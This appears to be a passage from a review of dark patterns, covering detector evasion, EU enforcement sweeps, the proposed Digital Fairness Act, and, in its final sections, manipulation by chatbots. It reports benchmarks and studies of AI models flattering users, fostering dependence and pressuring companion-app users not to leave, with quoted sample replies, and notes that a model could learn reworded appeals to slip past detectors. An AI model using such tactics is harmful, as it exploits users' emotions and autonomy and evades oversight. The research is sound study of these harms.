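Once companies know how a detector works, they can change their designs to avoid it. Fixed cut-offs are the easiest to exploit. A designer could get past the 60% limit for obstructive cookie banners with a banner that covers 59% of the window.

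In their 2025 crawl, Singh and colleagues found no cookie banners that offered only an "accept" button with no way to refuse or change settings. They attribute this to large fines. But refusing was still harder than accepting in 61% of cases in their EU sample. A detector that checked only for a missing option would pass a site that added a "Settings" link, even if refusing was still inconvenient. These findings don't show that companies were trying to fool detection software.

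Companies can also interfere with detectors. Rossi and Parkin's interviewees mentioned businesses that block visits from government internet addresses or write code that is hard for software to read, and thought that some might move deception to their own servers. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* points out that software can also read parts of a page that people never see. Two pages can therefore look identical to a visitor but lead a detector to different conclusions.

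Keeping a detector's rules secret would make evasion harder, but it would also make the results harder to defend. Three of the nine people Rossi and Parkin interviewed considered open-source software essential, because others must be able to check how a tool reached its findings. A better compromise is to publish the rules but not the time, location or route of each visit. Clear rules can also benefit customers, for example if a florist adds a working "Reject all" button only because a program checks for one.

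### Choosing cases for human review

A detector that misses a quarter of cases and is usually wrong when it flags a site can still help an agency that can investigate only a few companies. The agency doesn't need a complete list, and it can discard false alarms before contacting anyone. In the 1% example above, a team that reviewed 570 sites at random would expect to find about six with the dark pattern. Reviewing the 570 flagged sites would turn up 75, or 13 times as many for the same work.

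This is a good argument for using detectors to choose cases for people to review. The argument is weaker for patterns as rare as hidden costs were in the 2019 crawl, because reviewers would have to check well over 100 false alarms for each real case.

Relying on detectors also affects which companies regulators scrutinize. One official warned Rossi and Parkin that agencies might pursue certain practices simply because tools for finding them are easier to build. A shop with a clumsy countdown timer could attract more attention than one that hides a subscription behind a login, even if the subscription costs customers far more.

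Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sites is an inefficient way to find what the detector misses. In the 1% example, only 25 of the 9,430 unflagged sites have the dark pattern, so a team that checked 500 of them would expect to find one or two. The team would probably do better to start with sites where the software got stuck and with complaints from customers, who have seen the pages behind the login.

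## Sweeps and enforcement by regulators

Regulators have mostly looked for dark patterns by hand. In a sweep, many authorities check websites or apps for the same practices within a short period. They agree on a questionnaire beforehand, visit the services as a customer would, and pool their answers. This gives them a rough idea of how common a practice is and a list of companies to investigate.

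### Three international sweeps

Consumer authorities from 23 EU countries, Norway and Iceland ran the first of three sweeps, and the European Commission published the results in January 2023. The other two took place from 29 January to 2 February 2024. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) examined subscription services, and the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) examined privacy choices. Rossi and Parkin note that officials conducted both 2024 sweeps by hand.

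| Sweep | Authorities | Services checked | Share with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, published 2023 | 25 | 399 online shops | 37% |
| ICPEN, 2024 | 27 | 642 subscription websites and apps | 75.7% |
| GPEN, 2024 | 26 | 1,010 websites and apps | 97% |

The EU authorities looked for only three practices. They found that 42 shops used fake countdown timers, 70 hid information such as delivery costs or a cheaper option, and 54 used design or language to push customers towards a subscription or a more expensive product. They also checked the apps of 102 of the shops and found at least one of the three practices in 27.

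ICPEN's officials found more than one dark pattern on 66.8% of the services they checked. Sneaking and interface interference were the most common. Of the traders whose subscriptions renewed automatically, 81% gave customers no way to turn off renewal during the purchase. ICPEN did not decide whether any of these practices were illegal.

GPEN's officials tried to choose privacy settings, find privacy information, log out and delete accounts. They judged more than 89% of privacy policies to be too long or complex for many readers. On 57% of the services, the least private option was the most obvious and easiest to select, and 35% repeatedly asked users to reconsider deleting their accounts.

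### Why sweeps report higher rates than crawls

Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 11.1% of shops, far below any of these figures. Part of the gap arises because GPEN counts a long privacy policy as a dark pattern, even on a website with no other fault. More than 89% of services failed that check, so all of GPEN's other checks together added at most about eight percentage points to the headline figure.

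Officials also saw parts of a service that the 2019 crawler never reached, such as account deletion. ICPEN chose only services that sold subscriptions, so nearly all of them had a renewal date they could hide, whereas many of the shops in the crawl sold only one-time purchases.

Fake countdown timers allow a closer comparison, because both groups defined them in roughly the same way. The EU authorities found them on 10.5% of shops, while Mathur and colleagues confirmed deceptive timers on 140 of about 11,300, or 1.2%. The choice of shops is a more likely reason for the gap than the small difference in definitions. Rossi and Parkin's interviewees said that some sweeps are for general monitoring but others follow up a suspicion, and an authority acting on complaints has no reason to pick shops at random. The officials may also have needed less evidence to call a timer fake than the researchers,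 who watched each one for five days.

Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reports a more recent Commission statement that more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps contain manipulative marketing. The rise from 37% to more than 80% can be read as a trend only if both counts used the same checks on similar shops.

Sweeps have a clear advantage over unchecked software because a person has looked at every case. But dozens of people in different countries made those judgements, and they probably disagreed about "emotionally charged" language more than two researchers in one office would. The percentages are best treated as descriptions of the services that officials visited, and are weak evidence about the web as a whole.

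### From a suspicious page to a legal case

A sweep is only an early step towards enforcement. Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine people in the EU between January and April 2025 about what happens before and after a sweep. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and one each for a business, a campaigning organisation and a policy-making body. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews are better evidence of how the work is done than of how common any opinion is.

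A sweep can turn up more suspects than an agency can pursue, for example if several thousand florists' websites display "Only 2 bouquets left". One consumer official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Agencies narrow the list using complaints, press coverage, company size, their own priorities and sometimes flags from automated detectors. In some countries, an agency must also be able to explain its choice, so that no business can claim it was singled out unfairly.

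The agency then needs facts that aren't on the page. It may ask the florist for stock records or inspect its offices without warning. It also has to establish who owns the website, which can be hard. One interviewee described having to get a certified document from the registry because the output of investigative software was only "a hunch".

Next, a lawyer has to connect the facts to a particular legal provision, a step most detectors don't attempt. A program can classify the message as "scarcity", but the lawyer needs to know whether the florist made a false claim that could affect a purchase. One official told Rossi and Parkin that "even the mentioning of a dark pattern doesn't mean anything to me". Another found the term useful for studies but not for legal work.

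A few dark patterns, such as a cookie banner with no "reject" button, closely match what the law prohibits. Bouhoula and colleagues' audit tool is unusually well suited to enforcement because it checks a site's behaviour against conditions taken from the law. For most other patterns, there are few past rulings, and they don't clearly establish whether the design is legal. Regulators also rely on laws that dark pattern researchers seldom discuss, including the EU's Price Indication Directive, which covers how shops display prices and discounts.

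A small business that has broken the law, such as a florist, may get a letter before a fine. Agencies often give small businesses a chance to fix the problem, partly because a shop may have installed a supplier's plug-in without understanding what it did. Serious cases can go straight to a penalty. Some regulators and campaigners later check whether the change has lasted because, as one interviewee said, "maybe in one year they put back what they had before".

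### Evidence that a company can challenge

Companies can challenge fines in court, so investigators have to show exactly how they got their evidence. They take screenshots with the date and time, and some record countdown timers continuously. The choice of browser matters when they scan for cookies, because another investigator may have to repeat the test. Without these precautions, a company could argue that ordinary visitors saw a different page or that someone had changed the file.

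Several interviewees are wary of language models because of this need for traceable evidence. A data protection official said it was very hard to take their output "at face value", and interviewees reported errors such as a tool wrongly flagging information as missing. This error is especially troublesome because many dark patterns consist of missing information, and an official would have to search the whole page to check the result. One interviewee also said that public bodies have a legal duty to use AI whose results they can explain.

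Agencies also want to keep investigations confidential, because a company that learns it is being investigated might quietly change its website. They may also hold trade secrets obtained during inspections. One official therefore recommended running language models only in closed environments, and another advised against training them on sensitive material. Academic researchers usually want to publish their data, which makes it harder for agencies to share cases with them. Rossi and Parkin suggest that the two groups need places to test tools together, though confidentiality would still make this difficult.

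None of the nine thought software could handle a legal case alone. Their objections to current tools mostly concern records, reasons and responsibility, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't resolve them.

### Tools that authorities already use

Investigators already use a lot of software, mainly in the early stages. Scrapers copy pages in bulk. "Sock puppets", or invented user profiles, let officials see what a particular kind of customer would see. Virtual machines give them a clean computer for each test, and VPNs hide that the visit comes from a government office. Interface scanners find the buttons on a cookie banner and measure their contrast.

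Other programs analyze text. The interviewees described software that compares contract clauses with those that courts have already considered. Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, has a program, ARBUZ, that looks for unlawful clauses in standard contracts. For privacy cases, the European Data Protection Board released a free Website Auditing Tool in 2024, which officials can use to collect evidence from a site, such as its cookies, and produce a report.

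Much of the benefit of software is the time it saves on routine tasks: taking and dating screenshots, organising files and finding earlier decisions. Free, open tools also appeal to public bodies because they avoid the slow process of buying software. But collecting more material also means more to read, and one interviewee said of the results, "you still need to analyse them one by one".

Given these constraints, a tool that reliably recorded a cancellation process from start to finish might help an agency more than a detector with an F1 score a few points higher. The recording would provide evidence for a case the agency had already chosen, and the tool wouldn't need to classify anything as a dark pattern.

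### The gap in the Digital Services Act

European regulators have so far relied largely on general laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices, and the GDPR covers consent to the use of personal data. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act added an explicit ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but with two large limits.

First, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces that host other sellers, and not to a florist that sells its own bouquets on its own website. Second, Article 25(2) excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers. So even on a marketplace, consumer law would normally cover a false countdown that misleads shoppers, and the GDPR would cover a manipulative request for consent.

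In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because the site sold its blue "verified" check mark in a way that deceived users about which accounts were authentic. But most of the shopping patterns researchers have counted fall outside Article 25, the act's ban on deceptive design.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would fill much of this gap if Parliament and the member states adopt it. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would replace the 2005 directive and the 27 sets of national rules that implement it, while keeping the directive's substance.

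Article 10, the general ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces, borrows much of its wording from Article 25 but would apply to every trader with an online interface. It also covers interfaces likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour in some other way. Because the distortion only has to be likely, an agency wouldn't have to find customers who had actually been misled.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the blacklist of dark patterns in Annex I has ten entries. Her examples are fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Citing Euronews, which had seen the text before publication, Stanciuc (2026) adds false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups in *Digital Fairness Act*.

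These practices differ greatly in how easily a program could check them:

| Practice | Evidence needed | Could a program decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked extras | The state of each box before the customer touches it | Usually |
| Complicated refusal | Interaction traces for accepting and refusing | Only after someone sets a limit on extra effort |
| Repeated attempts to reverse a decision, including nagging pop-ups | A record of what appears after a refusal | Only after someone sets a limit on repeats |
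| Fake notifications | Proof that the event behind the notification didn't happen | Sometimes |
| False low-stock claims | Stock records, or code that invents the number | Sometimes |

The evidence needed to identify a fake notification varies, even within this one entry. If an app displays a badge for one unread message, a program can open the inbox and check whether it is empty. If the app displays a notice that someone has just viewed the user's profile, checking it requires the company's logs.

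Regulators don't have to argue that a blacklisted practice is unfair, but they still have to prove that it happened. The 2005 directive's blacklist already bans false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time, but the EU sweep found fake timers on about one shop in ten. Better access to sellers' records, or more investigators, might do more to reduce fake timers than a second ban.

*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, called for companies to be required to prove compliance once consumers report possible misconduct. A shop that claims stock is low would then have to prove it, since only the shop has the inventory records. This could be expensive for small shops, though, if a poorly supported complaint were enough to trigger the requirement.

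### Updates and fines

Because companies invent new designs faster than legislatures amend laws, Article 10(3) would let the Commission add or change blacklist entries through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt under powers the legislature has given it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that EU law reserves the "essential elements" of legislation for Parliament and the member states, and it could be argued that an outright ban is one. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but would extend it beyond digital practices, because the same blacklist also applies to ordinary shops.

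The Commission also needs the change from a directive to a regulation because it wants to investigate large cross-border cases itself and can enforce only rules that apply directly. In those cases it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep a separate scale for cross-border cases, with a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

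A company might have worldwide sales of €1 billion, including €100 million from the countries where it used the dark pattern. The Commission could fine it up to €60 million, while national law would have to set the maximum fine at €4 million or more. The actual fine might be much smaller.

Kitson reports the Commission's estimate that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, while Domínguez de Olazábal cites its estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year. The second figure is larger because it includes the value of people's time and covers the whole proposal, including its rules on games and advertising.

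### Objections to the proposal

Few critics object to banning dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal calls the blacklist one of the proposal's most promising parts, because years of case-by-case legal assessment have not stopped these practices from spreading. She is less happy with how the general ban relates to the Digital Services Act, since the two laws overlap and different authorities enforce them. Under the proposal, existing laws take precedence where they conflict with it, but an agency would first have to work out which law governs a particular screen.

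Her main complaint concerns addictive design, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Article 17 would generally require companies to let people turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business models and users' experience. That decision looks weak given the experiments on defaults, in which few people changed the preset option. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in, though respondents chose to take part and so don't represent the public.

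Ströbele Romero (2026) warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the rules, on an off switch, might become the next cookie banner that users have to click through. Meineck (2026) argues in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that the proposed Digital Fairness Act is too lenient on addictive features, personalised advertising and unwanted email.

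Some objections are much narrower and easier to address. Under the proposal, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly agreed at the end of the trial. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, supports this in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) but notes that it covers only trials that cost nothing, so a company could avoid the rule by charging €1 for the first month.

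Companies would have 12 months to comply after the regulation enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that could require changes to shopping interfaces across Europe. The regulation must first be negotiated, and under one published timetable, the rules would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

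## Applying these definitions to conversational AI

The rules and detectors described so far mostly deal with things a company has put on a screen, such as a pre-ticked box or a faint "reject" button. A chatbot can steer people using only its replies, which a language model writes afresh for each user. An investigator who loads a checkout page twice will usually see the same buttons, but one who says goodbye to a chatbot twice may get different replies. The reply may also be different for someone who has talked to the chatbot for months.

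A chatbot's influence can also build up over many replies. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) points out that manipulative replies come mixed with helpful ones, so users don't know which to question. In the paper's experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use five kinds of dark pattern. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted ones. Without warnings, participants went along with 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. Warnings that appeared as each message arrived cut this to 53.7%, although people who saw them didn't flag significantly more messages. User complaints will therefore miss a lot of conversational manipulation.

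The definition of dark patterns needs little change to cover conversational AI. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer users towards things they might not otherwise believe or do. Its definition doesn't require intent because training can produce manipulation that nobody planned. For example, people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter. But the definition also doesn't require the service to benefit, and some of the categories below are hard to call dark patterns unless it does.

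### Three benchmarks

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts in six categories. The prompts deliberately invite dark patterns. One describes a terrible day and asks the chatbot to be a friend. Another tests whether the chatbot changes the meaning of an opinion when asked to correct its grammar. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer. Three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged every answer, and three people labelled 1,680 answers as a check.

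| Category | What counts | Closest interface pattern | Rate according to Claude / Gemini / GPT-4o | Judges' kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | Disguised advertisement | 15% / 19% / 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | Nagging | 49% / 73% / 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it | Sneaking, trick wording | 49% / 66% / 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
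| Sycophancy | Untruthfully reinforcing the user's beliefs | Fake social proof, in part | 4% / 8% / 13% | 0.27–0.73 |
| Anthropomorphism | Claiming to be a person or to have human experiences | None | 18% / 40% / 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content | None | 56% / 50% / 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| All categories | | | 32% / 43% / 48% | 0.70–0.75 |

The paper's headline figure of 48% is GPT-4o's count, the highest among the three judges. The agreement figures imply that people found dark patterns in only about 35% of the answers they checked, which is closer to Claude's count. The judges agreed with people most closely on harmful generation. This category is the least like a dark pattern, because a user who asks for an essay praising starvation diets gets what they asked for, and the company gains nothing obvious by supplying it.

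Even the categories with familiar names have changed meaning. Sneaking on a website means hiding a charge, while in DarkBench it might mean softening a user's opinion about newspapers, even if nobody benefits. Nine of Brignull's 16 types, including hidden costs and "hard to cancel", have no counterpart in DarkBench because they usually occur in the app around the chatbot.

Sycophancy is the clearest addition. "You're right" can be honest or sycophantic depending on what the user claimed, so a detector needs the user's message as well as the reply. *The Siren Song of LLMs* compares flattery and sycophancy with confirmshaming because all three use feelings to influence a decision, though flattery uses praise instead of guilt. Kran and colleagues left out confirmshaming because they said chatbots rarely use that kind of emotional pressure, but companion apps turned out to use it often.

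*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) expanded the benchmark to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and tested nearly 40 models. One new category, "asymmetry abuse", closely fits the usual definition of a dark pattern because it means exploiting a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. Another, "substantive evasion", means dodging a difficult question instead of answering it or admitting a limit, much as a website might hide information. The other two new categories, "credibility hijacking" and "sophistry", apply only to models that display their reasoning, and cover reasoning that makes an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

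Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Three experts checked a sample of about 23%, but the main text doesn't report how well the experts agreed with the models. On average, models showed a dark pattern in 28.2% of Chinese tests and 28.9% of English ones. User retention was again very common, at 72.4% and 75.2%, while anthropomorphism was rare, at 4.2% and 2.1%. The lower overall rate doesn't show that models have improved since DarkBench, because the categories, prompts and judges all differ.

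Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rates, and Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 37.1% in Chinese and 43.6% in English. Liu and colleagues report an English rate of 11.7% for Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning, but the category figures average about 17%. They also excluded safety refusals, which could make cautious models look worse.

The third benchmark, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can recognise manipulation. It contains 401 prompts, each with a harmful and a safe answer, sorted into seven kinds of harm: legal, psychological, emotional, physical, economic, societal, and harm to autonomy. These categories describe consequences rather than techniques, so they don't correspond to interface patterns. Human experts supplied the labels, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.68.

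Six models had to judge whether each harmful answer was safe and identify the harm. Their scores ranged from 71.8 for Qwen 2.5 to 89.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The abstract gives the bottom of the range as 65.2, but that was the score of a simpler classifier used for comparison.) They identified physical harm 84.3% of the time but harm to autonomy, the focus of most definitions of dark patterns, only 71.4% of the time. Because the models judged only harmful answers, the test doesn't measure how often they would wrongly flag safe ones.

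All the models in these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published results for models from late 2026. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, but it tests whether models will persuade people when asked, not whether they steer their own users unasked. It found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

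### When users say goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a continuing relationship with a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn more from advertising, subscriptions and extras when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. In three sets of conversations, the share that included an explicit goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

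The team audited six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers independently checked the replies for manipulation and agreed almost perfectly. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had none. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%.

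These replies came after only four exchanges, so the tactics didn't depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show who was responsible for them. On three of the apps, the team talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai, for one, advertises user-created characters. A possessive reply may have come from a character's description, the model's training or a company's instructions.

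The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one taken from the audit. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

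| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
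| Says it needs the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies, and the experiments didn't test it. Every tactic tested kept people longer than the neutral reply. The paper's claim that engagement rose "up to 14x" refers to the number of messages, which was very low after the neutral reply. The most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

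Some of that extra engagement came from people trying to leave. The team read 250 of the conversations in which participants kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were going. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had "grabbed" them. Curiosity explained why hints worked, and anger partly explained why all five tactics increased the number of messages. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase.

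Guilt didn't work either, but participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are attached to their companion, because they have more to lose when it simulates distress. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, a hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, but neither is long enough to test that prediction.

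Hinting at something left to say kept people longest, but didn't make them significantly more likely to want to quit the app. A company that tracked only engagement and cancellations would have little reason to remove this tactic. The experiments measured how long people stayed after one goodbye, so they don't show whether people return more often or use the app for longer over the following months.

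### Four ways to judge one goodbye

Suppose a woman has been chatting with a companion bot on its free plan for 20 minutes and types "I have to go". The bot's reply has four sentences:

1. "Already? I've been waiting for you all day."
2. "Before you go, you asked me to remind you about your inhaler."
3. "There's something I've never told anyone."
4. "Voice calls are half price until midnight, so shall I switch them on?"

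The user says no and repeats that she is leaving. The bot asks if she is sure, and she has to refuse again before it says good night. If she had said yes the first time, the app would have charged her saved card immediately.

The company's records show that the bot doesn't run between conversations, so it can't have been waiting. The woman did ask for the reminder. The half-price offer has "ended at midnight" every night for three weeks, and nothing in the records corresponds to a secret. Four working definitions give different results:

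| Sentence | List of forbidden moves | Check of factual claims | Symmetry rule | Audit of whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting all day | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught if it recurs |
| Inhaler reminder | May be wrongly flagged | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Untold secret | Caught | Undecided | Missed | Caught if it recurs |
| Half-price calls | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

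An auditor could check the reply against a list of forbidden moves, such as the six tactics from the companion-app study. The first sentence suggests that the woman is leaving too soon, and the third offers her a reason to stay, so both use tactics on the list. The sales offer doesn't, because the researchers were looking for emotional appeals. A program that searched for phrases such as "before you go" would also flag the inhaler reminder, the most useful sentence in the reply.

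**A check of factual claims** works like the tests for countdown timers. An outsider could disprove the midnight deadline by coming back the next evening, but would need to know how the software works to disprove the bot's claim that it was waiting. Its claim to have a secret can't be checked, because the model can make one up when the woman asks. The check also misses true statements that the bot uses to pressure her, such as "You've left early every night this week", and wrongly flags fiction. If she had asked the bot to play a lighthouse keeper, "I've been watching the sea all day" would be false without deceiving her.

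Under a symmetry rule, leaving should be as easy as staying, and refusing an upgrade as easy as accepting it. In a conversation, the effort measure for websites could count messages instead of screens. The exchange fails both tests because the woman needed three messages to leave and only one to stay, and two to refuse the voice calls when accepting them would have taken one.

An auditor who counted taps might reach the opposite conclusion, because the user could have closed the app at any time. But many participants in the companion-app experiment wrote a polite reply even though they had a prominent "End Conversation" button. The count should therefore start at the user's first goodbye and end when the bot sends a reply that doesn't ask for anything.

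This rule misses emotional pressure that takes no effort to get past, so "I'll be so lonely. Good night" would pass. The rule could also wrongly flag a safety check. If the woman had written "I have to go, I can't do this any more", a good reply might ask whether she was safe, even though that would add a message. The rule would need an exception for such questions, like the one for identity checks when someone closes an account.

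An auditor could read several weeks of chats and count how often the bot raises a new subject after a goodbye. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions ended every turn with a question and urged them to come back later. One man felt better after his companion asked him to describe his low mood, but it then pressed him to say more. Hundreds of such questions could amount to a strategy for keeping him in the chat, even if any one of them is hard to object to.

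Some harms appear only after long use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The study doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the lower wellbeing, and even a complete transcript of the conversations wouldn't show it.

Auditing whole conversations requires access to very private messages. Averages can also hide a rare but serious incident, such as a chatbot threatening a user in one of 500 goodbyes. The main false alarm would be a user who likes long conversations. To distinguish enjoyment from manipulation, the company could randomly give some users a version that says good night after the first goodbye, then compare how long each group stays and how they feel about it afterwards.

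### Objections to these methods

Language models used as judges may share the faults of the models they assess. For example, a judge that has learned to flatter users may fail to flag flattery. DarkBench provides some evidence for this. Gemini's agreement with people on sycophancy was only 0.27, and Kran and colleagues found signs that Gemini was lenient about brand bias in its own model family. But models don't always favour themselves, since GPT-4o found brand bias in 63% of its own answers, more than either of the other judges did.

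Using judges from several companies and reporting their agreement with people for each category would reduce the problem. Human labels are also imperfect. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, users flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages but went along with 77% of the suggestions in them. Two of the researchers, who had studied the definitions, did much better, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.78 on whether a message contained a dark pattern. Some measures, such as the number of messages needed to leave, hardly need a judge.

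Another objection is that warmth isn't manipulation. The 34 young adults interviewed for *The Siren Song of LLMs* often considered politeness and flattery normal, and some preferred the manipulative replies because they were comforting or entertaining. DarkBench's user retention category is open to this objection. When a prompt asked for a friendly chat every day, Llama 3 replied that it would be "delighted". This reply may encourage dependence, but it is also a kind answer to a lonely person's request.

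A goodbye is a better test because the user has said they want to leave. A reply such as "I enjoyed talking to you. Good night" is warm and lets them do so. The audit found no manipulation in 200 replies from Flourish, an app meant to be emotionally supportive, so an app can offer support without pressuring people to stay.

Automatic filters may remove some harmless affection. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a language model that supervises companion chats. It reduced inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% and preserved 95% of appropriate interactions. At those rates, if 130 of 1,000 replies were inappropriate, SHIELD might reduce that number to 55 while altering about 44 of the 870 harmless ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that its developers tested it on artificial single-turn conversations, so this balance could be different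 in real relationships.

Lists of forbidden moves can also lead to new wording. A company that bans "Please don't leave" may end up with "The room feels quiet already". A model trained to keep people talking could find the new line by trial and error, much as an A/B test can select a misleading message. Defining each move by what it does, rather than by particular phrases, makes the ban harder to evade. *HRGuard* (2026), which deals with manipulation in relationships, shows how to test a detector for this weakness. Half of its 1,000 five-turn dialogues use the original wording, and the other half reword it while keeping the same labels. A detector that does much worse on the reworded half has probably learned the phrases instead of the tactics.

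If a rule requires a model's first reply after a clear goodbye to let the user leave, the model can't evade it by rewording its appeals to stay. But it could learn to make those appeals earlier, before the user says goodbye, and only an audit of whole conversations would be likely to reveal that.
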